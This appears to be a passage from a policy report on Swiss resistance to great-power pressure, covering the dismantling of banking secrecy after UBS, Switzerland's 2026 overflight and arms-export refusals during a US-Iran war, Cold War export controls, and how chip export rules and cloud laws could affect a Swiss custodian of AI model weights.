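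Otto Bruderer, a managing partner, told the court that Wegelin had not expected to be prosecuted because it had no American offices, believed it was obeying Swiss law, and was doing what other Swiss banks did, according to a Reuters report quoted in Law in Action's *Bank Secrecy*. Distance did offer some protection. Three of Wegelin's client advisers, whom prosecutors had also charged, lived in Switzerland and had not been arrested by the time the bank was sentenced in March 2013. But the bank itself needed dollars, which the Americans could reach.

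The 74 million dollars probably did not cause Wegelin's collapse, since the bank managed about 25 billion. Financial Advisor's *Swiss Bank Wegelin Charged With Helping US Clients Evade Taxes* reported that Wegelin had agreed to a sale to the Swiss banking group Raiffeisen days before the indictment, which suggests that the prospect of a charge was enough. The Swiss authorities had stretched their own law to save UBS, but Wegelin was small enough that the Americans could ruin it without risking a financial crisis, and Switzerland could let it fail.

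Other banks had taken the same risk. Hyposwiss, a private bank belonging to the state-owned cantonal bank of St Gallen, also operated only in Switzerland. In August 2008 its general counsel wrote that the UBS affair had nothing to do with Hyposwiss and asked why it should throw away a good business opportunity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Final Swiss Bank Program Category 2 Resolution*. Hyposwiss gave up its banking licence in 2014 and later paid a penalty of almost $50 million. Clients who left UBS took their money to such banks, so investigators who had started with UBS soon had reason to look at many others.

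### Parliament refuses, and the banks settle anyway

By 2013 the Americans were investigating at least 14 Swiss banks. In May the Swiss government proposed an urgent law, soon known as the "Lex USA", to let banks give the US Justice Department the information it wanted. This would allow the banks to "put the past to rest", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council enables banks to set about resolving tax dispute* (2013). The upper house approved the bill, but on 19 June the lower house rejected it by 123 votes to 63, which killed it.

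The opponents came from the right, the centre-right and the centre-left. They complained that they knew too little about the proposed deal and its consequences, and that it could set a precedent for other countries waiting to press Switzerland. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament kills divisive US tax bill* reported that supporters warned of unforeseeable damage to the banks and the economy. On the same day, however, both houses passed a declaration that the banks should settle their past with the United States and that the government should help them within existing law, which one deputy called "hot air for people who got cold feet". Parliament was mainly refusing to take responsibility for the deal, rather than rejecting the American demands.

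Two weeks later, the government offered to give banks individual permission to cooperate, which they needed because Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code forbids people in Switzerland to do a foreign authority's work without permission. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Tax dispute between Swiss banks and United States* (2013), banks could then supply information about their business, including the names of employees. Those employees had a right to know about it and to some protection against discrimination. Banks could also supply "leaver lists", which showed which accounts had closed and which banks had received the money, but not clients' names. Client data could still go to the United States only through administrative assistance under the tax treaty.

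On 29 August 2013 the Swiss and American governments signed a joint statement, and the Justice Department opened a programme for Swiss banks it was not yet investigating. A bank that thought it had broken American law had until the end of the year to ask for a non-prosecution agreement. According to the Swiss government's *Switzerland and United States sign joint statement to end tax dispute* (2013), the penalty was 20 per cent of the untaxed American assets in accounts that existed on 1 August 2008, 30 per cent for accounts opened in the following seven months, and 50 per cent for any opened after February 2009. A bank that had accepted ten million untaxed dollars from a departing UBS client in March 2009 therefore owed five million, equal to fifty years of fees at 1 per cent a year.

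The Americans could learn a good deal about clients without being given their names. If one bank's list showed when an account had closed and which bank had received the money, they could look for the matching deposit in the second bank's records and then request the client's name under the treaty. Participating banks also had to close the accounts of clients who would not comply with American tax law. The IRS offered reduced penalties to people who confessed, but from August 2014 it raised the penalty from 27.5 to 50 per cent of an account's highest value for clients whose bank the authorities had already publicly identified. By January 2016 more than 54,000 taxpayers with offshore accounts, in Switzerland and elsewhere, had come forward and paid over eight billion dollars.

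Between March 2015 and January 2016 the U.S. Justice Department signed agreements with 80 banks and collected more than $1.36 billion, an average of about $17 million per bank, according to its *Justice Department Reaches Final Resolutions Under Swiss Bank Program*. The banks must keep cooperating for as long as any related case lasts.

Parliament's refusal therefore changed little for the banks and probably helped no one else. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Signing of joint statement on tax dispute between Switzerland and United States* (2013), the rejected law would have created more legal certainty and protected lawyers and trustees better. Swissinfo's *Details of Swiss-US banking deal outlined* reported that the centre-right Radicals called the final deal "ugly and expensive" but better than the version they had voted down, while the Christian Democrats preferred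 the earlier one.

### Credit Suisse pleads guilty twice

The programme excluded Credit Suisse, then the country's second-largest bank, because the Americans were already investigating it. In May 2014 the bank pleaded guilty to helping thousands of Americans hide accounts over several decades, and agreed to pay 2.6 billion dollars. It also promised to comply with FATCA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Credit Suisse Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Aid and Assist U.S. Taxpayers*.

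In 2009 the Swiss authorities assumed that a criminal charge alone could destroy UBS. Credit Suisse, however, stayed in business for nine years after its conviction. Unlike UBS, it was not relying on state support in the middle of a banking crisis, and the Federal Reserve and New York's financial regulator announced their own settlements on the day of the conviction, so its business partners knew where it stood. Still, the case shows that the United States can punish a very large bank without closing it. That makes the threat easier to use, since prosecutors no longer have to choose between ruining a bank and not convicting it.

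The second plea came in 2025, when a Credit Suisse company admitted conspiring to hide more than $4 billion in at least 475 accounts between 2010 and about July 2021, and agreed to pay $510.6 million. Bankers had falsified records and processed paperwork for fictitious donations, which also breached the 2014 agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Credit Suisse Services AG Admits to Conspiring with U.S. Taxpayers*. Part of the evidence came from UBS. After taking over Credit Suisse in 2023, UBS found accounts in Singapore that seemed to be undeclared accounts held by Americans, froze some of them and told the Justice Department.

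Seven years of FATCA had not stopped some bankers at Credit Suisse from helping Americans hide accounts. The system relies on banks to identify their own clients, so the IRS cannot easily notice an account that a bank has left out. But UBS, which had needed a Swiss emergency measure to hand over client data in 2009, was now volunteering information to the Americans.

### The Swiss FATCA agreement

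Switzerland signed a FATCA agreement with the United States in February 2013. Parliament approved it that September, three months after rejecting the Lex USA, and banks had to apply FATCA from July 2014. The State Secretariat for International Finance's *Switzerland and United States sign FATCA agreement* gives the government's argument that Swiss banks would have to comply anyway, and would be at a disadvantage if competitors in other countries had simpler rules.

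The FATCA agreement follows what the Americans call Model 2, under which Swiss banks ask their American clients for consent and report those who agree directly to the IRS. To get data on clients who refuse, the United States has to request administrative assistance from the Swiss tax authority. Since September 2019 it has been able to make group requests, which describe a set of clients instead of naming them and can reach back to June 2014. This took ten years because the necessary change to the tax treaty, signed in 2009, was stuck in the US Senate. The State Secretariat for International Finance's *FATCA agreement* (2026) also notes that Switzerland cannot interpret the agreement on its own and sometimes has to consult the United States.

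Swiss banks send data on Americans' accounts to the IRS, but the Swiss tax office receives no equivalent data on Swiss residents' accounts in the United States. The Swiss government has wanted to end this since 2014, when it decided to negotiate a change to Model 1, under which the two tax authorities exchange data automatically. The countries signed the new agreement in June 2024. The Swiss Federal Council said in *Federal Council initiates consultation on changing the FATCA model* (2025) that Switzerland should no longer provide the information unilaterally.

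Swiss law has to change first. The government originally planned the change for January 2027, then moved it to 2028. In June 2026 it postponed the change again, to January 2029 at the earliest, as KPMG's *Switzerland* (2026) reported. Until then the old model applies. Even afterwards the exchange may not be equal, because the standard American text for such agreements commits the United States to report the interest and dividends that partner countries' residents earn, but not their account balances. Under the new model, American clients will also lose the right to withhold consent.

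### Automatic exchange with everyone else

Other governments wanted the same information. In March 2009, within weeks of the UBS handover, Switzerland accepted the international standard on administrative assistance, which covers ordinary tax evasion as well as fraud. By 2012 it had amended more than 40 tax treaties to match. It also tried to offer money instead of names, through agreements with Germany, Britain and Austria under which Swiss banks would tax their clients' investment income at source. Automatic exchange of account information soon replaced that approach.

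Under automatic exchange, banks find out where each client is resident for tax purposes and report the accounts of foreign residents to the Swiss tax authority, which sends the data to the client's home country once a year. Swiss banks began collecting the data in 2017, and the first exchange took place in 2018. Partner states send Switzerland the same kind of data in return. The United States does not take part, although it gets much of the same data through FATCA.

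Switzerland is still extending its reporting system. In June 2026 the government asked parliament to approve an updated agreement with the EU that also adds help with recovering unpaid value-added tax (Swiss Federal Council, *Automatic exchange of information between Switzerland and EU*, 2026). Similar rules for crypto-assets entered Swiss law in January 2026, but they will not operate before 2027 because a parliamentary committee stopped work on the list of partner countries (Swiss Federal Council, 2025).

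### What remains of banking secrecy

Banking secrecy survives mainly for people who live in Switzerland. Article 47 of the Banking Act is still in force, and a Zurich bank does not report a Zurich resident's account to the local tax office. Since 2018, the Swiss tax authorities have often known more about their residents' accounts in Paris than in Zurich.

Foreign clients, including Americans who refuse consent under FATCA, can still appeal to the courts before Switzerland hands over their data through administrative assistance. Automatic exchange protects them much less, because no authority decides on individual cases and clients can do little more than have errors corrected.

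Tax treaties also generally allow the receiving state to use the data only for tax matters. Switzerland can complain or stop cooperating if a partner breaks that rule, but it cannot get the data back. The 2013 joint statement was looser. It let the United States use personal data from the banks for law enforcement or "as otherwise permitted by U.S. law", which leaves the United States to set the limits.

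### Why the exception spread

Within ten years a measure that the Swiss authorities had justified by the danger to a single bank had become a routine procedure.

| From | Whose data | How Switzerland allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | 255 UBS clients | Order by the regulator |
| 2010 | About 4,450 UBS accounts | Agreement approved by parliament after a court had blocked most of it |
| 2013 | Clients of 80 more banks, without names | Government permits after parliament had rejected a law |
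| 2014 | American clients of nearly all Swiss banks | FATCA agreement approved by parliament |
| 2018 | Clients resident in partner states | Automatic exchange approved by parliament |

Part of the explanation is that the agreement of August 2009, one of the first concessions, had already made requests about other banks possible. The banks' interests also changed. They had a reason to defend secrecy while it attracted clients, but after the Wegelin indictment it mainly exposed them to prosecution. In 2013 the Swiss Bankers Association regretted that parliament had rejected the Lex USA and urged the government to make the American programme possible. A government resisting a foreign demand needs the companies concerned to resist too, and by then the banks wanted to settle.

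Refusing in February 2009 would probably not have allowed Switzerland to prevent all this. Congress wrote FATCA for the whole world, and by the end of 2018 the United States had agreements in force, or treated as in effect, with 113 jurisdictions, most of which had never had a case like UBS's. A Swiss refusal might even have made American lawmakers more determined. The early concession probably influenced the timing and terms more than the outcome. The later measures also rested on better law than the first one. In 2009 the clients learned of the handover after it had happened, whereas FATCA gave Americans more than a year's notice to declare their accounts or close them.

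## When has Switzerland refused a great power, and what did refusal cost?

In the disputes over bank data, Switzerland resisted the United States for a few months at a time and then gave way. Within a week in March 2026, it turned away American military aircraft bound for the war on Iran and announced that it would license no new arms exports to the United States while the war lasted. Neither refusal seems to have done it much harm. Its earlier refusal to let Germany and others pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine hurt Swiss arms makers and led to a change in the law.

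### Two weeks to call it a war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Before it applies the law of neutrality, the Swiss government expects fighting between states to have reached a certain length and intensity, according to the foreign ministry's factsheet *Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial* (EDA, 2026). On Monday 9 March, answering a member of parliament, Foreign Minister Cassis still spoke only of a "conflict". That Friday the government's spokeswoman announced that there was a war between the United States and Israel on one side and Iran on the other, which made the United States a belligerent in the government's view (Marjanović, *Federal Council has made up its mind*, 2026).

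Cédric Wermuth, co-president of the Social Democrats, complained that the government should have stopped arms exports to the United States much earlier. Susanne Vincenz-Stauffacher, co-president of the centre-right Radicals, defended the wait, pointing out that the position was unclear because President Trump had already declared the war over.

The delay matters because the rules are firm only once the government finds that they apply, and the government alone makes that finding. Here the government took 13 days. In a shorter war, a government that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington could have put off the finding until the fighting ended. But the government did not use the delay to help American arms buyers, because it had issued no new licences for exports to the United States since the first day of the war.

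### Eleven requests to cross Swiss airspace

One of the direct routes from the United States to Iran runs partly over Switzerland, so the finding had an immediate practical effect. On Saturday 14 March the government refused American requests for two reconnaissance flights planned for the next day and approved two transport flights and a maintenance flight, according to Bernama's *Swiss Government Rejects Two US Overflight Requests* (2026).

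It also told officials how to handle later requests. They could approve flights that were clearly unrelated to the war, and humanitarian or medical flights, such as those carrying the wounded. They should refuse if requests exceeded the normal number and they could not establish what the flights were for, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland refuses two US requests for flyovers linked to Iran war* (2026). Switzerland therefore did not have to prove what was on board an American aircraft before refusing it.

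The civil aviation office received eleven American requests between 5 and 23 March. It approved four and the United States withdrew one, according to Swissinfo's *Neutral Switzerland denies airspace for US military flights to Iran* (2026), which leaves six refusals. Three of the four approvals came on 14 March, and the office approved only one of the six requests not decided that day. It also rejected a request from the United Arab Emirates.

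Switzerland still allowed some American government flights through its airspace, under an annual licence for certain named state aircraft. The licence excludes flights that would give military support in the war. Flights under it need no individual approval, so Switzerland presumably relies on the United States not to use it for the excluded flights.

Ruag, the company that maintains the Swiss army's equipment, was also destroying old munitions in Switzerland for the US Army during the war. SRF's *Iran-Krieg* reported that the defence ministry saw no neutrality problem in this and that more orders were due. Scrapping old ammunition does not obviously help anyone fight, but allowing it shows how narrowly the Swiss authorities interpreted the restrictions of neutrality.

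The refusals cannot have surprised Washington. After the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Switzerland had also banned overflights and arms exports to the countries involved, as Reuters noted. A refusal that follows precedent is easier to accept because it does not look like a judgement on the particular war.

### New arms licences for the United States

On 20 March the government applied the War Materiel Act of 1996 to arms exports to the United States. The Act, as it then stood, barred licences for any country involved in an international armed conflict, so Swiss companies could not obtain new ones for the United States. Switzerland had already gone years without granting a definitive arms licence for Israel or Iran, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Iran conflict* (2026).

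Existing licences remained usable because the government had concluded that they were not relevant to the war for the time being. It asked experts from the economics, foreign and defence ministries to keep reviewing that conclusion. The same group reviews exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and of specific military goods that fall outside the War Materiel Act. The law firm Walder Wyss (2026) told its clients that these exports remained permissible in principle, though under closer scrutiny.

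The halt therefore affected only future orders. The United States was the second-largest buyer of Swiss arms in 2025, at 94.2 million francs or about a tenth of the total, according to Particle.news' *Switzerland Halts New Arms Export Licenses to U.S.* Even if the ban lasted for years and Swiss companies lost all of that business, the loss would be tiny compared with what the government feared in 2009 that a UBS collapse would cost. The effect on American forces would be small, since the United States accounts for 42 per cent of the world's arms exports.

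### What followed

The parties agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, and the United States and Iran agreed another in mid-June. By early July the United States was striking Iran again, according to *US-Militär greift Iran wieder an* (Frank, 2026). The Swiss halt had no fixed end. In June the trade database entry *Federal Council strengthens export controls toward the United States on neutrality grounds* (Global Trade Alert, 2026) listed no revocation date. The halt's legal basis was American involvement in an armed conflict, so the July strikes gave the government a reason to keep it.

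AFP's *Switzerland refuses US overflights linked to Mideast war* (2026) reported that Trump fiercely criticised Britain at the start of the war for its reluctance to let American forces use its bases, and threatened Spain with trade measures for refusing. Switzerland seems to have escaped similar treatment. The simplest explanation is that air bases matter far more to a military campaign than a few hundred kilometres of Alpine airspace. Britain and Spain are also NATO allies, from whom Washington expected help.

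The United States went on using Switzerland as an intermediary. Switzerland represents American interests in Iran, and it kept that channel open even while its embassy in Tehran was closed. It consulted both governments before starting to reopen the embassy in April, according to the foreign ministry's *Situation in the Middle East* (2026). In June it hosted talks at the Bürgenstock resort, where the two governments set up a high-level committee to continue negotiations (Swissinfo, *Switzerland welcomes 'constructive progress' in Iran-US talks*, 2026). Russia, by contrast, had refused Swiss representation in 2022 because Switzerland joined the sanctions. Refusing American aircraft did much less harm to Switzerland's standing with the United States than joining the sanctions did to its standing with Russia.

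American arms supplies to Switzerland continued as well. In October the Swiss defence minister, Martin Pfister, announced that the first parts of the country's Patriot air-defence system should arrive by mid-2027 and that Switzerland could buy directly from the manufacturer (Bulleri 2026, *Pfister kündigt an*). This is only weak evidence that Washington bore no grudge, since arms sales are scheduled separately.

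### The tariffs

Switzerland had good reason to fear American economic pressure. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, with exceptions such as pharmaceuticals, while the rate for EU goods was 15 per cent. In a joint statement on 14 November, the United States agreed to lower the Swiss rate to 15 per cent. Switzerland promised to lower tariffs on American industrial goods and some food, with duty-free quotas for beef, bison and poultry, and Swiss companies planned to invest 200 billion dollars in the United States by the end of 2028. The statement was not binding, and the two countries still had to negotiate a trade agreement. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind these tariffs did not authorise them, but the president had other legal ways to impose tariffs.

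There is no known link between the tariffs and the decisions on Iran. Still, the Swiss government refused the reconnaissance flights four months after the joint statement, knowing how quickly Washington could make Swiss exports more expensive. It had made concessions on trade, where no law prevented them, but on overflights it could cite a rule, and Washington did not press the matter, at least in public.

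### Ammunition that Germany had already bought

The refusals over Ukraine were harder to defend abroad. In 2022 Germany twice asked Switzerland for permission to send Ukraine 12,400 rounds of ammunition for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank that could shoot down Russian drones and cruise missiles. Germany had bought the rounds decades earlier, but buyers of Swiss arms had to promise not to pass them on without Swiss consent. Switzerland refused both times, and it also refused similar requests from Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland eases arms export rules as its industry is shunned by Europe*. Robert Habeck, then Germany's vice-chancellor, said he could not understand Switzerland's refusal.

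Switzerland reasoned that because it would not let its arms reach Russia, equal treatment meant it could not let them reach Ukraine. In late 2021, months before the invasion, parliament had also written into law a ban on arms sales to countries at war, and the government had no power to make exceptions.

Germany had the ammunition and could physically have sent it anyway. The Swiss refusal was effective only because Germany chose to keep its promise. Switzerland could have punished a breach only by refusing to sell Germany more.

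Switzerland's refusals prompted European governments to cut off Swiss arms manufacturers, according to Swissinfo's *How should a neutral country like Switzerland handle arms exports*. Brigitte Haeberli-Koller, a member of the upper house, told parliament that "our neighbouring countries no longer buy from us", as Revill reported for Reuters in December 2025.

That was an exaggeration if taken literally. The government has said that about 80 per cent of Swiss military exports still go to other European countries, and if the American share in 2025 was a tenth, total exports that year came to more than 900 million francs. Much of the evidence of damage comes from people who wanted the law changed. The industry association Swissmem argued in *Sicherheit braucht industrielle Kompetenzen* (2026) that the rules encouraged companies to move production abroad, and that foreign partners had become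 wary even of Swiss dual-use products, which the War Materiel Act does not cover. If so, the damage went well beyond the arms industry. Swissmem counts about 14,000 jobs in that industry and about 137,000 in dual-use production, but it gave no figure for lost dual-use orders.

Arms made up only 0.7 per cent of Swiss exports in 2024, so the economy as a whole could bear the loss. But the loss fell on a few companies that could make a strong case to parliament that Switzerland needs an arms industry to defend itself and that the industry cannot survive on Swiss orders alone.

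### What voters approved in November 2026

Parliament eased the export rules in the War Materiel Act in December 2025. The Social Democrats, Greens, Green Liberals and other groups forced a referendum, and on 29 November 2026 voters approved the change by 54.3 to 45.7 per cent (Meduza, *Swiss voters approve easing restrictions on arms exports to 36 Western countries*, 2026). Two months earlier, 70 per cent of voters had rejected stricter neutrality. Guy Parmelin, the president of the Confederation, said the amendment gave the government back its room for manoeuvre (Xinhua, *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules*, 2026).

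The text, Swiss Parliament's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2025), makes three main changes:

- Being at war no longer rules a partner state out. The government must approve exports to such a state unless there are extraordinary circumstances and Switzerland's foreign, neutrality or security interests require a refusal.
- Buyers no longer have to promise in every case not to pass Swiss arms on. The government may still demand the promise for the same kinds of reasons. For parts that go into an international supply chain, it will generally not ask.
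- The government may depart from the licensing criteria in extraordinary circumstances. If it does so for a single case, it must inform parliament's security committees within 24 hours. If it does so by ordinance, the ordinance lasts at most four years, and the government can extend it once.

The 36 partner states include the United States, Canada, Japan and all EU members. The list had 25 states when parliament passed the reform. The government added the other 11 itself, with effect from July 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states* (2026). The government will also decide when the reform takes effect.

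Direct arms deliveries to Ukraine are still illegal (Keaten, 2026, *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners*), and the old ban still covers every other country at war that is not on the list. The law of neutrality also still binds Switzerland, whatever voters decide. The government says that a partner state at war may receive Swiss arms only if it does not use them in that war. The new legal article does not mention this condition, which follows from a neutral state's duty to treat warring states equally. As long as Switzerland sells nothing to Iran, it cannot sell the United States anything that would be useful against Iran.

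If Switzerland made its March 2026 decision under the new rules, it would still have to refuse new licences for arms that American forces could use against Iran. But the law of neutrality covers only goods that matter to the war in question. In a war fought entirely at sea, for example, a neutral state could go on exporting equipment for ground troops, according to the foreign ministry's factsheet. The old Act banned those exports too, so officials did not have to decide which goods were relevant. In future they will have to judge each case, and they will need special reasons to refuse Washington.

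The reform's effect on Ukraine depends on how the government uses its discretion. If Germany can buy Swiss ammunition without promising not to re-export it, Germany can send it to Ukraine without asking Switzerland. The Social Democrats, who opposed the reform, expected the government to keep demanding this promise where Ukraine was concerned, because it had always cited neutrality when refusing re-exports there (SP Schweiz, 2025). In that case, the reform would not allow the re-exports that had provoked the dispute with Germany.

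Evelyne Schmid, an international lawyer at the University of Lausanne, raised a different objection. She told the legal magazine plädoyer (2026) that the buyer's promise is the main way to keep arms from unwanted recipients. Without it, an armed group or an authoritarian regime could get them through a single intermediate buyer. The government can still demand the promise whenever it sees a risk, as supporters point out, but it would have to foresee the risk and be willing to offend a partner by saying so.

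Switzerland's 2022 limits on dual-use exports to Ukraine turned out to be mostly a formality. It abolished the special permit for these exports from September 2026, partly because it had approved every application that needed only this permit, according to the law firm Schellenberg Wittmer's *Switzerland lifts sanctions on exports to Ukraine* (2026). The ordinary export controls still apply.

### Why some refusals were cheap

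| | Overflights, 2026 | New arms licences for the US, 2026 | Re-exports to Ukraine, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rule | Clear once the government had found that there was a war | Clear: no licences for a country at war | Clear, but the countries asking thought it made no sense |
| Who decided | The state alone | The state, on applications from private companies | The state, relying on the buyer's promise |
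| How much the other side needed it | Little: aircraft could fly around | Little: existing licences continued | A great deal, for Ukraine's air defence |
| Price of refusing | None that is visible | Some future orders | Lost orders, and pressure to change the law |

A clear rule helped in all three cases, as supporters of strict neutrality would expect, but the UBS affair showed that it is not enough by itself. In the Ukraine case, the rule moved the pressure from the individual decision to the legislation. Germany could not get its ammunition released by persuading a minister, and four years had passed by the time parliament and the voters changed the law. A delay like that is valuable to anyone who needs protection only for a limited time.

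It also matters who controls what the great power wants. Swiss airspace belongs to the state, and no company stood to lose its American business over a refused flight. With UBS, the Americans could threaten the bank itself. Arms makers are somewhere in between, because they could not override the government's refusal, but they lost money from it and used their influence to change the rule.

How much Switzerland suffered for refusing a great power depended mostly on how badly that power needed what it asked for. An American reconnaissance aircraft that cannot cross Switzerland can take a slightly longer route, but only UBS had the names of its clients. Governments press harder for things they badly need, so the refusals of 2026, which did Switzerland little harm, are weak evidence of what it would do under that pressure.

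The Ukraine refusals come closest to a real test, because the need was urgent and several friendly governments were asking at once. But those governments threatened nothing worse than buying their arms elsewhere. Since 2008, Switzerland has made no lasting refusal to a great power that both badly wanted something and made serious threats to get it.

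## How can a great power get its way without an open demand?

The United States asked openly for UBS client data and for a route through Swiss airspace, and the Swiss authorities had to answer. At other times it got what it wanted from Switzerland more quietly. In 1951 it held back goods that Swiss industry needed until Swiss officials privately agreed to tighter controls on exports to the communist bloc. From 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug that sold cipher machines to governments around the world. Either method could work against a custodian of AI weights, because the custodian would buy its chips abroad and hold something that foreign intelligence services badly want.

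### The Hotz-Linder agreement

The United States restricted its own trade with communist countries from 1948. In the winter of 1949–50, it and its European NATO allies set up CoCom, a committee that listed goods none of them would sell to the East. Switzerland refused to join because it considered membership incompatible with its neutrality. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) explains that the United States could not accept this refusal because Swiss firms made many of the listed goods, and Czechoslovakia was already trying to buy through Switzerland what CoCom countries would no longer sell it. CoCom's European members also didn't want to give up sales that would go to a competitor in a neutral country.

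Switzerland introduced controls to stop Western goods from passing through to the East, and promised to keep its own strategic exports to a "normal" level, meaning no more than in 1949–50. This satisfied Britain and France but not the United States, which blocked many Swiss attempts to buy essential goods from American suppliers.

An American delegation under Harold Linder then came to Bern. *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State* (Patterson, 1951), a telegram from the American legation, describes one of the meetings, in early July. The Swiss had collected export figures from about 900 firms, but only for some of the listed goods. Linder complained that their idea of normal trade would let 1951 exports reach double the 1949–50 level. He wanted no quota at all. The Swiss answered that neutrality required normal trade and that an embargo was impossible for them.

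Then Homberger, one of the Swiss negotiators, asked what would happen to the American export licences that Swiss buyers were waiting for. Linder replied that he could not possibly recommend granting them under the circumstances. Later that day the Swiss proposed another meeting for the next morning, and the Americans thought their firmness had shaken the Swiss.

In the telegram, Linder mentions the licences only when a Swiss negotiator asks about them. He didn't need to say more, because the Swiss needed Western supplies even to make the goods they sold to the East. *Five events that shaped contemporary Swiss-American relations* (Wong Sak Hoi, 2024) describes the American pressure more bluntly, as a threat of economic sanctions.

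The two sides reached a compromise that month, known as the Hotz-Linder agreement after the chief negotiators. Switzerland promised to cut its exports of many strategic goods further, from the "normal" level to an "essential" one, which was still a little looser than CoCom's own rules. The agreement was oral, and Jensen-Eriksen quotes the judgement that it made Switzerland a secret member of NATO's system of economic warfare.

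### How Switzerland squared it with neutrality

The Cold War was not formally a war, so the difficulty lay in neutrality policy rather than the law of neutrality. The historian Sacha Zala told Wong Sak Hoi that Switzerland avoided a formal treaty to preserve its neutrality on paper. Without one, the government could describe its export controls as independent policy. As early as 1949, it had warned the Americans that if the talks became public, it would have to flatly deny any intention of cooperating.

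Switzerland later argued that its neutrality covered only political and military matters, which would exclude trade. That is hard to reconcile with its negotiators' earlier statement to Linder that neutrality required normal trade with both sides. Switzerland seems to have narrowed its definition of neutrality once the wider one became too hard to maintain.

Pressure was not the only reason for the Swiss concession. E. A. W. Bullock of the British Foreign Office suspected that the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians". The economic loss was also fairly small, because trade with the Soviet Union did not matter much to the Swiss economy as a whole, although some machine makers considered it vital, according to *Swiss economic relations with the Soviet Union during the Cold War*. Switzerland was not unusually weak either, since Sweden made a similar unofficial agreement in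 June 1951, after the United States had limited and delayed Sweden's supplies of strategic materials.

Switzerland also kept refusing anything that would have made the cooperation visible. *Switzerland: Evaluation of Laws for Controlling the Transfer of Technology*, a CIA assessment declassified in 2012, records that Bern would not accept an American customs attaché. It also refused to consult American officials about particularly sensitive exports, because it saw such consultation as tantamount to joining CoCom. These refusals would have made Switzerland look more neutral to a Soviet official than it was.

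### Chips and models today

A modern custodian would depend on foreign supplies too, above all for its chips. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which sorted countries into three groups. Companies from 18 allies and partners could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Switzerland was in the large middle group. For each country in that group, the rule limited most imports of these chips up to 2027 to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip at the time.

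Switzerland received no demand that it could accept or refuse when a US export rule left it off a list of 18 favoured countries. The restrictions prompted an urgent question in the lower house from Simone Gianini, which appears in an annex to the Swiss Federal Council's 2025 report on digital sovereignty, *Souveraineté numérique de la Suisse*. Neutrality probably wasn't the reason for Switzerland's exclusion, since neutral Ireland was on the list while Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were not. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before most of it took effect.

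If the rule had survived, its limit on chips would hardly have affected a small custodian. Each buyer in the middle group could have imported the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, many times what a single large model needs. The provisions on weights would have mattered much more, because they required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with an exemption for recipients based in the United States or the 18 favoured countries. A Swiss custodian would not have qualified, so the American government could have stopped a deposit before it left the country. The order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that Washington does not need a general rule to do this.

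A newer American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that remotely supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). A custodian in Geneva that ran models for a Chinese company could therefore need American permission for its chips, even if the model was Chinese and the contract was under Swiss law. Whether a site with a few dozen chips would need a licence depends on how the Commerce Department applies the word "significant".

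In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

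The draft would affect closed Chinese models, the kind worth putting in escrow, but not a model like Kimi K3, which anyone can download. If a closed Chinese model ran in Geneva on American chips for a Chinese company, the custodian might need Washington's permission for the chips, and the depositor might need Beijing's permission for the model.

### Data held by American cloud companies

A custodian that rented its computers from an American company would be exposed to the CLOUD Act, a US law passed in March 2018 that lets American prosecutors obtain data that American technology companies control, even if the data is on servers abroad. The Swiss Federal Council says it is unclear how the Act relates to immunities under international law, so the Council cannot be sure that data Swiss authorities store with an American company stays confidential. The company can contest an order in an American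 court, but the federal data protection commissioner, Lobsiger (2025), pointed out in *Public Cloud und Datenschutz* that there is no legal remedy in Switzerland.

Encryption solves this only if the customer encrypts the data before sending it, because a provider that encrypts data can also decrypt it. Federal security rules require encryption but don't specify who must do it, because many office programs, such as shared document editors, work only if the provider can read the data. Running an AI model raises the same problem, since the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Sealed enclaves avoid this only if the custodian can trust the chip's maker.

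According to the government's report, the Swiss authorities could also completely lose control of services they buy from foreign companies if a state forbids its companies to deal with Switzerland. A contract promising 99.9 per cent availability would not help, because no technical measure or private contract can stop a provider from suspending its service. In *Swiss Government adopts report on Switzerland's digital sovereignty* (2026), von Meiss and Burrichter, two officials at the Swiss foreign ministry, write that states are increasingly willing to use access to their technology as a means of pressure, and that federal risk management does not yet take enough account of this.

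The government's remedies are modest. It set up a working group, with a mandate until 2027, to assess such risks, propose measures and look for ways under international law to protect official data from other states, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council adopts report on Switzerland's digital sovereignty* (2025). The government keeps its most sensitive data in its own cloud at the justice ministry, but it considers complete self-sufficiency unrealistic because Switzerland is a small, expensive market and lacks some of the raw materials for computer hardware, including rare earths. The report concludes that Switzerland will continue to depend on other states. It also warns against relying on treaties unless the other state is likely to keep them, and that is least certain when a treaty would deny a great power something it badly wants.

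### Which controls would reach a custodian

Custodians that only store weights are less exposed to these controls than those that also run them.

| Control | Encrypted files in a Swiss-owned vault | A model running in Switzerland for beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
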